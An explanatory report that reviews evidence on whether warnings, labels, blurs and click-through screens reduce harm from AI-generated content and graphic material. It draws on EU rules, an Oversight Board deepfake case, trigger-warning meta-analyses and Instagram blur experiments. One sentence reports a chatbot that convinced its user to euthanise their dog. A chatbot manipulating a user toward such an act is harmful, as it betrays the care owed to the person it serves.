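# Do warnings, blurring and click-through screens reduce harm from AI-generated content?

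## What these devices are and what reducing harm would mean

Warnings, labels, blurs and click-through screens are notices and barriers that companies put on or in front of content that might hurt somebody. Social media platforms have long used them on graphic footage, nudity and disputed claims. They now also appear on AI-generated content, meaning text, images, audio or video produced by generative AI, and chatbot makers display cautions inside their products. Lawmakers require some of them too. According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), the EU's AI Act requires clear labels on deepfakes from 2 August 2026, and companies must also tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot. Under the Act, a deepfake is an AI-made or AI-altered image, audio or video that resembles real people, places or events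 and would falsely appear authentic.

Warnings, blurring and click-through screens are all mild measures. *I Won the Election!* (2021), an analysis of how Twitter handled posts, distinguishes hard moderation, where the platform removes content or accounts, from soft moderation, where the platform leaves the content up but informs people about it or limits its reach. Labels and blurs are forms of soft moderation.

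Platforms sometimes go beyond soft measures and remove content. When a platform restricts a post in the EU, the Digital Services Act requires it to give reasons, which are collected in a public database. Sekwenz (2026), in *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?*, found about 153 million of these statements filed under synthetic media between September 2023 and April 2026. About 130 million reported a removal and about 1.4 million a label. These figures do not show whether posts were removed because AI made them, or how often platforms add a label without filing a statement.

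### What each device does

A company that leaves content up can label it with a fact, warn people about it, interrupt them before they see it, or obscure it.

A label adds a fact without hiding the content. "Made with AI" under a photograph is a label, and so is the verified badge beside a celebrity's name. A March 2026 draft of the EU's labelling code, which Sekwenz analysed, proposed two label icons: "AI GENERATED" for content made entirely by AI, and "AI MODIFIED" for existing work partly altered with AI.

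A warning is a message that something ahead may cause harm. *Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation* (Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson, 2002) reviews two decades of research and lists four parts of an effective warning: a signal word such as DANGER, the hazard, the consequences of exposure to it, and an instruction for avoiding it. The label "Made with AI" has none of these, so the reader has to work out whether a synthetic picture is a threat or just an illustration. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) reports a similar distinction between process-based labels, which describe how content was made, and harm-based labels, which describe its potential to mislead and are therefore warnings.

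A contextual warning appears beside the content, and a reader can ignore it without doing anything. An interstitial blocks the content until the person acts, usually by clicking. In *Adapting Security Warnings to Counter Online Disinformation*, Kaiser, Wei and colleagues (2020) built one of each, drawing on research on browser security. Their contextual warning was a line of bold text and a red-and-white icon next to a Google search result. Their interstitial filled the page after a participant clicked the result, and the participant had to press "Learn more" and then "Continue" to reach the site.

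An interstitial doesn't have to contain a warning. A page that asks visitors their age, for example, interrupts them without giving a warning. Meta's *Providing context on sensitive or misleading content* describes another example, in which a Facebook user who tries to share a news article more than 90 days old first sees a screen about the article's age but can still share it.

Obscuring makes content hard to see, by blur, greyscale or a cover. It needs no words at all.

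A single screen can combine several of these devices. Meta puts warning screens over violent imagery, some nudity and posts about suicide. When such a screen blurs the picture, shows a caution and requires a tap, it is a sensitive-content screen, and adding the words "AI-generated" would also give it a label. If people who see the screen look away more often, the cause could be the blur, the words or the need to tap. Researchers can identify the cause only with an experiment that varies these features separately.

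The terminology adds to the confusion. Morrow, Swire-Thompson and colleagues (2022), in *The emerging science of content labeling*, define a content label as "information about information" and count sensitive-content warnings as labels. *SoK* (2022), a survey of content moderation, uses a separate term, "quarantine", for a warning page that people must deliberately click past. A claim that "labels work" could therefore refer to any of these devices, so it helps to check what participants saw.

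### Who might be harmed

Harm has to happen to somebody, and with AI-generated content there are at least four candidates.

- The viewer who is upset. Someone scrolls into a gruesome or sexual image and feels distress. It makes little difference whether the image is real.
- The viewer who is deceived. Someone believes a fake, and then votes, pays or panics on the strength of it.
- The chatbot user who is led astray. Someone takes bad advice from a conversation. In one reported incident a chatbot convinced its user to euthanise their dog.
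- The person depicted in a fake. Someone's face or voice turns up in a video that they never agreed to and may never watch.

The split draws partly on *Not My Voice!* (Hutiri, Papakyriakopoulos and Xiang, 2024), which sorts people affected by AI-generated speech by whether they are the subject of the system, interact with it, suffer because of it or are excluded from it. The distinction matters in the paper's example of swatting, where a perpetrator uses a synthetic voice to deceive the police by phone, and officers force their way into an innocent person's home. The person in the house never hears the voice, so a notice on the audio could help them only indirectly, if the officer on the phone heeded it.

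Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, coded 499 publicly reported incidents by hand and found that most hurt someone other than the system's user. They contrast this with an earlier analysis of 639 reports about AI of all kinds, in which the vast majority of incidents hurt the user. Li and colleagues caution that their set is probably not representative. Incident databases record single, often sudden events, so harm that builds up over months of chatbot use would rarely appear, and the count may well understate harm to users. Still, a device that acts only on the person looking at the screen can do little about much of the reported harm.

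### A fabricated video behind a blur

Suppose someone uses AI to make a sexual video of a real woman and posts it without her consent. The platform leaves the video up but blurs it and adds a warning and a label identifying it as AI-generated.

The blur may spare viewers who would have been upset, if they leave it on, and the label may tell viewers who would have believed the video that it is fake, if they read it. Neither applies to the chatbot user. The video of the woman is still online, and anyone who taps through the blur can watch it, record it and send it to her employer. The label might help her a little with people who would otherwise have thought the footage real.

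The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, considered a similar case in *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video* (2026). The case concerns an eight-second Instagram clip of a woman in a tight dress, with her underwear visible in a few frames. Two users reported it, but no human reviewed their reports. One of them appealed and told the Board that the clip impersonated a friend, who had already closed her account. When the Board asked Meta about the post, Meta's experts concluded that it broke no rule and restricted it to adults. Meta reasoned that it had no sign the woman was a real person, since she had not reported the clip herself.

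An age limit, like a blur, affects who sees the video but leaves it in place. The Board ordered removal, finding that the age limit did not meaningfully stop the video from circulating. It also found that a label would not be enough, because the harm comes from people sharing and viewing such images, not only from being deceived by them. The Board had taken the same position in *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024), where it called removal the only effective protection and cited research on victims' experiences, including shame, isolation and a loss of dignity.

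If viewing is part of the harm, a blur that cuts the number of viewers cuts some of the harm. How much depends on the uncover rate, the share of people who lift a screen and look, and on who those people are. A stranger who scrolls past was never much of a threat to the woman in the video, and the people most likely to tap are probably those who went looking for it or who know her.

### The chain from notice to harm

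A warning can reduce harm only through the person who sees it, and several things have to go right in order. Kaiser and colleagues use a standard five-stage model from warning research, in which people must notice the warning, comprehend it, believe it, feel motivated to heed it, and behave as its issuer intended. *Pictorial cigarette pack warnings*, which pools experiments on smoking, uses a similar sequence, from noticing through reactions, beliefs and intentions to behaviour. Combining motivation with action and adding the reduction of harm gives five steps: the warning is noticed, understood, believed and acted on, and harm is reduced.

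Losses compound at each step between seeing a warning and acting on it. Suppose 70% of people notice a warning, 70% of those understand it, 70% of those believe it and 70% of those act on it. Then about a quarter of the people shown the warning act on it (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.24), even though a survey of any single step would show a fairly high rate of 70%.

A warning can raise awareness without changing behaviour. The United States has required a text warning on alcohol since 1989, and *Developing cancer warning statements for alcoholic beverages* reports that studies found some effect on awareness and recall but no significant change in behaviour, probably in part because the warning is hard to spot. But in a Canadian trial described in *Nature and Potential Impact of Alcohol Health Warning Labels*, liquor stores put new labels, one of them about cancer, on most of their drinks, and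 alcohol sales fell compared with a control municipality.

The last link can fail even when every earlier one holds. Each viewer of the fabricated video might notice the warning, believe it and turn away, but the woman would still have to live with a video that anyone can open.

Most studies measure an early step between a warning and any reduction in harm. Wogalter and colleagues write that the ideal test is whether people comply in real settings, but that cost and risk rule this out in many, if not most, situations. Researchers therefore ask whether people noticed a warning, remember it, or intend to obey it. Wogalter and colleagues add that very few warnings in use have been tested at all. Similarly, Kaiser and colleagues point out that the earlier disinformation studies they reviewed showed people screenshots of simulated posts and asked how truthful the posts seemed or whether they would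 share them. These answers are useful for finding where a warning fails, but they are weak evidence that it reduced harm.

### Reading the experiments

In a randomised experiment, researchers decide by chance who sees the device, so the groups start out alike. Any later difference larger than luck would produce must then come from the device. The control group does not see the device, so its scores show what would have happened without it.

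An invented example shows how the numbers work. Researchers show disturbing AI-made images to 1,000 people, put a warning in front of the images for half of them, and measure distress from 0 to 100. The control group averages 40 and the warned group 36. Cohen's d expresses that gap in standard deviations, the usual measure of how widely individuals' scores spread. If the standard deviation is 20, then

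d = (40 − 36) / 20 = 0.2

By convention, a d of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. At d = 0.2, the warned and unwarned groups overlap heavily. If one person is picked at random from each group, the warned person will be the less distressed of the two about 56 times in 100.

A confidence interval is the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well. Researchers usually calculate it so that, over many repeated experiments, 95% of such ranges would contain the true value. In the example it runs from about 1.5 to 6.5 points, so a true difference of zero looks unlikely. With only 100 participants, the same four-point gap would have an interval from roughly −4 to 12. That would be a null result, meaning the experiment did not detect a difference. Both a large benefit and a modest harm would fit the data, so the result would not show that the warning is useless. A null result with a narrow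 interval around zero is more informative, because it rules out any effect big enough to matter.

### Protection or liability-shifting

Companies say these devices protect people. Meta says its warning screens shield viewers and give them control over what they see, while content that breaks no rule stays up. It adds that its internal research strongly supports the screens and that the vast majority of users agree with them. Users' approval is useful to know, but it doesn't show that the screens reduce harm, because people can like a screen that does nothing to ease their distress.

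The rival answer is that the devices mainly shift blame and legal liability, because once a notice is in place, whatever follows looks like the choice of the person who clicked. Sekwenz does not go that far, but she describes labelling as a practice that spreads responsibility across AI providers, the organisations that deploy their systems, platforms, uploaders and recipients. She also points out that tools for flagging suspected fakes rely on users who may be unable to recognise one.

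Evidence that these devices protect people would come from randomised experiments in which people shown the device did better on outcomes such as distress, false belief or dangerous decisions. The benefit would have to last in real use, even as people get used to seeing a warning and stop heeding it. If people overlook or misread a device, outcomes do not change, and companies keep it after learning this, the device is better explained as a way to shift liability. That explanation is also more plausible when a company aims the device at someone other than the person being harmed, as Meta did with its age limit.

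Experiments can show what a device does more easily than why a company chose it, and a warning could both reduce harm and shield its issuer. Kaiser and colleagues raise the possibility that an interstitial may turn people back because clicking through is a nuisance, not because they understood the warning. Those people would be safer, but the ones who clicked through would have a good argument that they never made an informed choice.

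## Warnings meant to prepare people for upsetting content

A trigger warning is a notice that upcoming material may distress people, particularly by reviving memories of something that happened to them. Bellet, Jones and McNally (2018) note in *Trigger warning* that these warnings were first used to help people with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and then spread widely. Psychologists have tested them on several thousand people, and the results are some of the best evidence on whether a plain warning helps viewers who are upset. The experiments described here used stories, novels, film clips and lectures, not AI-generated material, but the results should apply reasonably well to synthetic images, which can upset viewers much as real ones do.

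### How a warning is supposed to help

Supporters believe that warnings help people prepare, which softens their reaction, and help those at risk avoid the content. *Student reactions to traumatic material in literature* (Kimble, Flack and colleagues, 2021) gives classroom examples of both. A student might sit at the back so they can leave easily, read the text at a time and place that suits them, or book a session with a counsellor.

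Research on how people manage emotions gives some support to the idea that preparation helps. In a 1998 experiment, people who followed an instruction to reappraise a disgusting film clip while watching it reacted less strongly than people who simply watched. If a warning prompts the same effort, it should help. But research on expectations suggests that warnings could also make people more upset. Patients who hear about a treatment's possible side effects report more of them, and in two older studies, viewers told to expect disturbing footage were more upset by it.

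Bellet and colleagues ran the first direct experiment on trigger warnings in 2018. The warnings mostly had very little effect, but they slightly raised anxiety among readers who strongly believed that words can cause harm. The same team later failed to reproduce that result. The experiment excluded anyone who had been through an extremely distressing event, which removed about half the people who started it, including many of the people trigger warnings are meant for.

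### Twelve studies pooled

*A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings, Content Warnings* (Bridgland, Jones and Bellet, 2023) combined the experiments available by early 2022. According to *Trigger warnings*, a post on the mental health research blog The Mental Elf, the team screened 236 abstracts and kept 12 studies. Each study had to use a warning that the content might stir memories or emotions connected with a person's past, which excluded general notices such as a PG-13 film rating. Each also had to measure at least one of four outcomes: distress before the content, distress after it, avoidance, or comprehension.

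The 12 studies supplied 144 effect sizes from more than 7,000 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand. Effect sizes from the same study are not independent, so the team used a three-level model that treats them as nested within studies.

| Outcome | Studies | Pooled d | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response affect (feelings after the content) | 9 | 0.02 | −0.05 to 0.10 |
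| Avoidance of the content | 5 | 0.06 | −0.09 to 0.21 |
| Anticipatory affect (feelings between warning and content) | 5 | 0.43 | 0.09 to 0.77 |
| Comprehension | 3 | 0.06 | −0.02 to 0.14 |

The effect sizes come from the 2022 preprint, as reported in Life in Mind's summary of the same name, and the study counts come from the Association for Psychological Science's *Caution*. The journal version's abstract describes the same pattern in words, with no effect on emotional reactions or learning, a reliable rise in anticipatory affect, and mixed findings on avoidance.

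The estimate for response affect is the strongest evidence against the claim that warnings prepare people. Its interval is narrow and excludes even a small benefit (d = 0.2). In a randomly chosen pair of one warned and one unwarned person, the warned person would be more distressed about 51 times in 100, which is close to chance.

For anticipatory affect, the same comparison gives about 62 in 100. Warned people feel worse while they wait, but how much worse is uncertain because the interval from five studies runs from a trivial effect to a fairly large one.

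The evidence on whether warnings lead people to avoid material is less settled than the evidence on how they feel when they see it. The interval for avoidance includes a small effect, and Bridgland and colleagues conclude that warnings either make no difference to whether people engage with the material or, in some circumstances, make them more likely to (the forbidden-fruit effect).

Eleven of the 12 studies concluded that the warnings did not work, and the other concluded that their benefits and risks were hard to separate. Nearly all the studies ran for a single session with Western adults, so they can't show how warnings affect teenagers or people who see them every day for years.

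### Inside one set of experiments

In six experiments for *Trigger Warnings Are Trivially Helpful*, Sanson et al. (2019) recruited 1,880 people, both psychology students in New Zealand and paid online workers. They kept 1,394 after excluding people who had failed checks, had seen the material before or had not done the tasks properly. They told participants that the study was about reading comprehension or learning, so nobody signed up expecting anything unpleasant.

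Participants first rated their negative feelings on a scale from 10 to 50. They were then randomly assigned to see a warning or no warning. In the first two experiments, the warning read "TRIGGER WARNING: The following story contains violence and death". Everyone then read a story or, in the later four experiments, watched a short film. The stories and films covered topics that usually get trigger warnings, such as child abuse, murder, car crashes and domestic violence. Each film had a harsher and a milder version. For example, a speeding driver crashes in one version and narrowly escapes in the other.

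Afterwards, participants rated their feelings again. They spent about three minutes reading an unrelated article on atoms or cells, while pressing a key whenever the story or film came back to mind. They also reported on a questionnaire how often they had intrusive thoughts and tried to push them away, and answered five questions that tested whether they understood the article.

In every experiment, at least 81% of warned participants remembered seeing a warning. In the fifth, Sanson et al. asked people before the film how negative they expected it to be on a scale from 1 to 7. Warned participants averaged 5.63, and the rest averaged 3.15. So people noticed, understood and believed the warning, steps where many warnings fail.

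The warnings made almost no difference to how people reacted to the material. Pooled across the six experiments, warned participants reported 0.25 points more negative feeling afterwards, on a scale where the largest possible difference was 40 (interval −0.51 to 1.00). They had about a quarter of an intrusive thought fewer. A few measures leaned towards a benefit. On the questionnaire, warned participants rated their intrusions 0.84 points lower out of a possible 25, a gain of 0.12 standard deviations, and the interval excluded zero. For scale, Sanson et al. cite a review of therapy for PTSD in which treated and untreated patients differed by 1.60 standard deviations.

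Among unwarned viewers, the harsher film version raised negative feeling by roughly 5 to 9 points compared with the milder one. The scale could therefore detect a difference in distress, which helps to answer the concern that the material was too tame to upset anyone and so left a warning nothing to improve.

A better objection is that Sanson et al. relied entirely on self-reports. They concede that measuring physical reactions might give different results, since people who know exactly when an electric shock will come react to it less physically, even though they rate it as no weaker. Most trigger warnings, however, don't tell people exactly when the upsetting content will appear.

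### Why the anxiety did not turn into preparation

Anxiety before the content shows that people took the warning seriously. It would be useful if they spent the time preparing, but the evidence suggests that they mostly don't. *Unprepared* (Bridgland, Barnard and Takarangi, 2021) asked people what they thought they would do if they came across a warning, and concluded that thinking of one does not prompt preparation. In Heterodox Academy's *The Illusion of 'Following the Science' in the War Over Trigger Warnings*, the meta-analysts describe a study that asked participants what came to mind when they saw warnings related to their own worst experience. The large majority mentioned no useful way of coping. Bridgland told the Association for Psychological Science that the anxiety "doesn't seem to be any sort of helpful emotional preparation".

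The most likely reason is that the warnings contain no instructions. Wogalter and colleagues listed four parts of an effective warning, one of which was a way to avoid the hazard. The film warning in Sanson et al.'s experiments had only the other three: a signal word, a hazard and a consequence (that viewers might find the content disturbing). Participants in the 1998 experiment knew what to do because the researcher had told them to reappraise the clip. People who read a trigger warning have to think of a coping technique themselves in the few seconds before the content starts, and many don't already know one.

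Bridgland is studying whether training in emotion regulation would help people use a warning. She still gives warnings in her classes, but tells students that a warning won't change how they react and encourages them to take steps of their own.

### Better wording

The meta-analysts doubt that bad wording explains these findings, because the studies they pooled included many kinds of warning, both vague and specific, and the results varied little.

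A newer trial complicates this. *How the wording of a trigger warning changes our psychological response* (Setionago, 2026) reports that a team led by Hannah Willems randomly assigned 143 healthy adults to one of three notices before a 12-minute film of physical and sexual violence and a fatal car accident. One group read a detailed warning that described the violence and mentioned possible reactions, such as anxiety or unwanted memories. Another read only that the content might be distressing, and the third saw an ordinary age restriction. All participants then kept a diary of unwanted memories of the film for three days.

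Neither warning reduced anxiety before or after the film. But people who read the vague warning had more unwanted memories than those who read the detailed one, and felt less able to cope with them. The group that saw only the age restriction had no such increase. The researchers suggest that a vague warning leads people to expect a threat without knowing what it is, so they stay alert and memories of the film return more readily.

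This is a modest finding, since each group had fewer than 50 people and overall distress did not differ. Willems, Glombiewski and colleagues (2026) conclude in *How to Design a Trigger Warning*, a conference abstract covering two studies, that warnings are most beneficial when they specify the content and outline the reactions it may cause. In the film trial, though, the detailed warning looked better mainly in comparison with the vague one. The trial gives companies a reason to avoid notices that say only "sensitive content", but it does not restore support for the claim that a well-written warning makes the content less upsetting.

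### Do people at risk stay away?

Avoiding upsetting content takes no emotional skill, so it might work where preparation fails. Kimble and colleagues tested whether students would avoid such content when it was easy to do so. They asked 319 undergraduates at four American universities to read passages from Toni Morrison's novel *The Bluest Eye* that depict physical and sexual assault. Every student could instead choose, privately and without penalty, to read a passage of the same length from the same book that contained no assault.

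Of the 319 students, 305 read the assault passages. So did 126 of the 130 who had experienced physical or sexual assault, and 41 of the 42 whose symptoms suggested PTSD. The other 14 students switched, and the reason they chose most often was that the other passage seemed more interesting.

Defenders of warnings reply that volunteers for an experiment have already agreed to look. This is a strong objection to Kimble and colleagues' study, because the consent form told everyone that the reading would involve assault, so anyone determined to avoid the subject could have stayed out. The researchers also suspect that some students read on because they felt they ought to. The objection is weaker against Sanson et al., whose participants had no advance notice. Only 16 people across that study's six experiments quit straight after seeing the warning, although leaving a paid task is harder than scrolling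 past a post. Outside the laboratory, Flinders University's *Curiosity killed the trigger warning* (2025) reports that nearly 90% of young people who saw a warning during a week of daily life looked anyway.

Some people do turn away. In *Experiences of Social Media Platforms' Policies and Restrictions Related to Self-Harm Content*, one interviewee described scrolling past triggering posts to avoid being set back. The average effect of warnings on avoidance can be close to zero even if a few people like this exist, and the pooled interval is wide enough to allow for them. Warnings may matter most for these people. But the experiments rule out that warnings keep large numbers of viewers away.

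People also disagree about whether turning away is good for somebody with PTSD. Avoidance is a symptom of the disorder, and treatment encourages patients to face reminders of their trauma. This argument against turning away fits a university seminar better than a social media feed. A therapist chooses the reminder and stays with the patient, whereas someone who unexpectedly sees an assault clip in a feed has no such help.

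### People whose own history matches the content

The most serious gap in the evidence concerns trauma survivors, the people trigger warnings were invented for. In the meta-analysis, 142 of the 144 effect sizes came from samples that included survivors, but an effect measured across a mixed sample may not hold for the survivors in it. Most of those survivors will also have lived through something other than what the story or film shows.

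*Helping or Harming?*, a preregistered experiment, randomly assigned 451 trauma survivors to read passages from world literature with or without warnings. The researchers found no evidence that the warnings helped, including among participants who reported a PTSD diagnosis or probably had PTSD. The meta-analysts also found similar results whether or not the content matched a person's trauma.

In their last experiment, Sanson et al. also looked at people whose own experiences matched the film. Although 89% of participants had been through at least one potentially traumatic event, only 58 had both experienced something like a bad car accident or domestic abuse and watched the harsher film about it. In that group, warned viewers felt 2.41 points less negative than unwarned ones, with an interval from 7.33 points less to 2.52 points more. Sanson et al. call the effects trivially small. The average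 is small, but the interval includes a benefit about as large as the gap between the harsher and milder films, so 58 people are too few to show whether the warnings helped.

Kimble and colleagues followed their readers for two weeks, which helps show how much harm a warning could prevent. Right after the assault passages, distress averaged between 5.1 and 5.6 on a scale from 0 to 10, whether students had survived an assault, another trauma or none. Two days later it was below 3. Students with probable PTSD were more distressed throughout, but their PTSD symptoms had not worsened by the end. Only 24 of them were in that final comparison, however, and the researchers acknowledge that printed fiction is milder than video. There is no sign so far that warnings help people whose past trauma matches the content, but the grounds for ruling that out are weak.

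### Popularity and respect for choice

Sevincer, Tenbrueggen and Sokolis (2024), in *Students' Beliefs About Trigger Warnings*, surveyed 205 German students and analysed the 198 who had not heard of the meta-analysis. Of these, 83% said teachers should give warnings before potentially upsetting material.

Students' support for warnings comes partly from a mistake about what warnings do, since 48% believed that a warning would lead them to avoid the material. But only 31% expected a warning to soften their reaction, while 37% expected it to make their reaction worse and 60% expected to feel bad before seeing the material. Many students evidently want warnings for some reason other than comfort. As with Meta's screens, the popularity of warnings doesn't show that they reduce distress, but it does suggest that measures of mood miss something students care about.

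The obvious argument for keeping warnings is that people are entitled to decide what they look at, and a warning gives them the information to do so. The British Psychological Society's *Do trigger warnings work as intended?* (2023) reports the meta-analysis but calls abandoning warnings uncalled for, because many people will find them useful for making an informed decision. The Mental Elf's post gives the example of some Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people, for whom seeing the image or name of someone who has died can violate a strongly held cultural prohibition. A warning lets them keep to the prohibition, a benefit that a questionnaire about anxiety would not measure.

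A more modest claim is that warnings make people feel respected, but the experiments are discouraging. In *Sending Signals*, Pratt, Jones and colleagues (2025) showed 738 American undergraduates videos of an instructor beginning a lecture on trauma with a trigger warning, a statement that the classroom was a safe space, both or neither. The trigger warning had no overall effect on how caring or trustworthy the instructor seemed. The safe-space statement, which told students they could disengage if the material became too distressing, improved both, but it also made the instructor seem more politically liberal and more supportive of censorship. In the Willems trial, participants who saw a warning reported feeling highly respected, but so did those who saw only an age restriction, so the feeling can't be attributed to the warning.

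The stronger version doesn't depend on how viewers feel, so no result about distress can refute it. But it sets two conditions that many warnings don't meet. First, the warning has to tell viewers what the content is. Participants in the self-harm study asked for warnings that name self-harm or suicide. Some students in *Medical students' views on the value of trigger warnings in education* likewise preferred plain "content statements", which give objective information, to an announcement that something might trigger them. Second, viewers need an easy way to avoid the content, as Kimble and colleagues' students had with their second passage. By that standard, "this content may be disturbing" barely respects a viewer's choice, while "this video shows a dog being killed", with a skip button, does.

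## Blurred images and the choice to look

With a text warning, people have to turn away to avoid seeing a picture. A blur keeps the picture hidden until the viewer does something, so avoiding it takes no effort. A blur might therefore succeed where a plain warning doesn't.

Companies blur images for two purposes. A sensitive-content screen, such as Instagram's, covers an image until the viewer lifts it, so it protects only people who leave it in place. For content moderators, who check whether posts break a platform's rules, the blur can stay on while they study the image, so it has to make looking less upsetting.

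Most of the experiments on blurred images and the choice to look at them come from one group of psychologists at Flinders University in Australia, which is a reason for some caution. Like the trigger-warning researchers, the group did not set out to test AI-generated material.

### How often people lift the cover

Since 2017, Instagram has put sensitive-content screens over some pictures, intending them for material it wanted to keep online. The examples it gave the news site Inverse included animal-rights posts that expose abuse and posts about famine or war. People publish these pictures so that others will see them, so it would be bad if nobody uncovered them. The screens are supposed to let people who would be hurt by a picture avoid seeing it.

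Bridgland, Bellet and Takarangi (2022), in *Curiosity Disturbed the Cat*, ran the first experiments on whether people choose to uncover blurred images. They asked Instagram users how likely they would be to uncover one, and about 80% wanted to. In a follow-up, participants could uncover a single blurred image or press "next photo", and about 85% uncovered it.

A single image is a poor model of a social media feed, where people see one picture after another. Simister, Bridgland and Takarangi (2024), in *To look or not to look*, therefore placed a series of screens among neutral and pleasant pictures. About 85% of participants removed the first screen, and about half removed every one.

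In *A nervous wait* (2023), Takarangi, Bridgland and Simister describe this mock feed in detail. The 263 American participants clicked through it at their own pace for five minutes. They saw about 62 images on average, about 20 of them unpleasant and covered by a screen. Half the participants saw Instagram's 2017 caution about "offensive or disturbing" content, and half saw its later one about "graphic or violent content". The wording made no difference to how often they looked.

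On average, people lifted 71% of the screens. About 52% of participants lifted every screen, 5% lifted none, and the other 43% lifted some, which works out at a little under half of the screens they saw. This middle group is easy to miss in a headline about the 85% who looked, but it suggests that many people use the screens to decide picture by picture whether to look.

The experiment probably made people more willing to look than they would be at home. The researchers told participants that they would answer questions about the images at the end, which gave them a good reason to look. The team also excluded 34 of its 300 recruits because they had lifted screens thinking the task required it. Others may have felt the same pressure less strongly.

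Bridgland told PsyPost, a psychology news site, that taking part in a laboratory study is "inherently coercive". Her team's 2025 diary study is useful because it followed 261 people aged 17 to 25 through seven days of ordinary social media use, without asking them to look at anything. Flinders University's figure of nearly 90% who looked comes from this study.

The "nearly 90%" figure seems to count everyone except the consistent avoiders, including people who looked once and skipped the rest, so it is not the share of blurred images that people uncovered. Dolan (2025), in *Trigger warnings spark curiosity more than caution, new research indicates*, reports that only about half the participants saw any warning during the week. The result therefore rests on roughly 130 people, who saw about four warnings each. Around 11% of them consistently avoided the content, and more than a third always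 looked.

According to The Independent, the warnings in the diaries included text and notices on videos as well as blurred images, so the diaries also can't show the effect of blurring alone. Participants reported on their day afterwards and may well have forgotten blurred posts they scrolled straight past, which would make looking seem more common than it was. Still, in both the diaries and the experiments, most people looked at least some of the time.

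### People at risk do not turn away more often

If the screens worked as intended, people with more symptoms of depression, anxiety or PTSD would leave them in place more often. No study from the Flinders group has found this. Simister and colleagues found that people uncovered images at similar rates whatever their vulnerabilities, and in the diary study neither trauma history nor symptoms predicted who avoided content with warnings.

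Vulnerable people might even be keener to look. *The Dark Side of Curiosity*, an early conference poster (Takarangi, Bridgland and Bellet, 2020), reported that the wish to uncover an image was particularly common among people who felt more depressed or had lower well-being. But participants only said what they would do about one picture, and the pattern did not reappear in the mock feed or the diaries, so this is weak evidence that the screens attract people at risk. There is stronger evidence that vulnerable people don't avoid the images more than others do, though it comes from general samples, in which few people are likely to have been seriously ill. Someone with severe PTSD might behave differently.

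The largest body of evidence from people with a relevant history comes from a British survey about self-harm images. *Experiences of Social Media Platforms' Policies and Restrictions Related to Self-Harm Content* analyses answers from 5,294 people, 95% of whom had a history of self-harm. After seeing an example of a censored post, 64% said they would be very likely to click on one like it, and another 27% said they would be likely to. About 3% said they would be unlikely or very unlikely to.

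These are stated intentions from volunteers whose average age was 19, and very few of them were men or boys. The researchers do not claim that they represent the wider population. But these are the viewers for whom tapping to reveal an image could matter most. About three-quarters of those with a history of self-harm reported harming themselves more severely as a result of seeing such content online. A survey can't establish that the images were the cause, and about half the respondents said the effect on their mood depended on how they already felt.

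In the same survey, 83% of respondents had seen self-harm content they had not searched for, and 73% had seen a censored post on an "explore" or "for you" page, where the platform picks what to show. In those cases, the platform recommended a post it had already judged to need a cover. Not recommending such posts would also protect people who can't resist looking behind the cover.

Covering a picture can also hurt the person who posted it. Most respondents (89%) thought that a blur or warning could draw more attention to that person. About a fifth had had a post censored or removed because it showed healed scars, and about 90% of this group described the experience as harmful or extremely harmful at the time. Blurring alone may be less hurtful, since the question combined covering with removal, but it still treats the person's body as disturbing content.

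### Forbidden fruit, or only a failure to deter

The Flinders researchers often attribute the high uncover rates to the forbidden-fruit effect, in which restricting something makes it more attractive. Flinders University's *Warning screens fail to deter Instagram users from seeing graphic content* (2023) adds the Pandora effect, in which people are especially willing to engage with something when the outcome is uncertain and likely to be unpleasant. Bridgland also suggests that people look because short, vague warnings leave a gap in their knowledge that they want to fill.

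If prohibition attracts people, almost any warning should make them more eager to look, but if they are trying to fill a gap in what they know, telling them what the picture shows should make them less likely to look.

High uncover rates don't prove any of these effects. Suppose 100 people scroll past a gruesome photograph with no screen over it, and all of them see it, at least briefly. If Instagram covers the photograph and 85 of them lift the screen, 15 fewer people see it, and the screen hasn't attracted anyone who would otherwise have missed it.

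A screen attracts people if it makes them look more than they would have without it. It is hard for a screen to increase the number of people who see a picture in a feed, because nearly everyone would see the picture anyway. A warning could more easily increase viewing of a video that doesn't play automatically or an article behind a link, because many people would never have opened those. A blur might also make people stop and study a picture they would otherwise have passed in half a second, and the uncover rate would not measure that extra attention.

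In *Is forewarned forearmed?*, Bridgland (2021) found that people seemed more eager to view distressing material when it carried a trigger warning than when it carried a neutral message. She called this "preliminary support" for a forbidden-fruit effect. Flinders University made a stronger claim in *Trigger warnings generating ‘pandora effect’* (2023), announcing that the meta-analysis of trigger warnings had found them more likely to increase views. But the pooled estimate for avoidance was close to zero, which is much stronger evidence that warnings fail to deter people than that they attract them.

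More than half of the people in the diary study who looked gave curiosity as their main reason. In the Instagram experiments reported in *Beyond the blur*, Simister (2024) asked participants why they had lifted screens and sorted the answers into four motives: seeking information, positive feelings, negative feelings and avoidance. Participants endorsed information seeking most strongly. She then varied how much the screens revealed. People most often lifted screens that, like Instagram's, gave no information about the picture, and least often lifted those that described the content.

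This result suggests that much of the tapping comes from not knowing what is under the blur. It fits less well with the idea that people tap because the picture is restricted, since a description leaves it just as restricted as before. A description may also deter people by telling them that they won't like the picture. Either way, Instagram's vague screens encourage curiosity, which leads people to tap through them.

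Warnings could attract some people even if their average effect is near zero. In the self-harm survey, about 36% of respondents said a warning that specifically mentioned self-harm would make them more likely to click, and 35% said it would make them less likely. One participant in the diary study said, "Sometimes my brain wants to be triggered." For people like this, a precise warning may make the content easier to find. This evidence is self-reported, but a company that covers self-harm images should not assume that everyone responds to a description in the same way.

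### Screens raise anxiety without softening the picture

Even if most people look, the screens could still help by making the picture easier to bear. Takarangi, Bridgland and Simister tested this in three experiments in *A nervous wait*.

Participants felt more anxious and more negative after the five-minute mock feed than before it, although they could have left every unpleasant picture covered. Either the pictures or the screens could have been responsible, since everyone saw screens and nearly everyone uncovered at least one picture.

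The researchers then removed the sensitive pictures. In an experiment with 203 people, everyone saw 20 neutral and 20 pleasant images for five seconds each, mixed with either 20 sensitive-content screens or 20 plain grey panels with no warning. Participants could not uncover the screens or panels. Anxiety rose among people who saw the sensitive-content screens (d = 0.39) and barely changed among those who saw the grey panels (d = 0.02). Negative feelings followed the same pattern.

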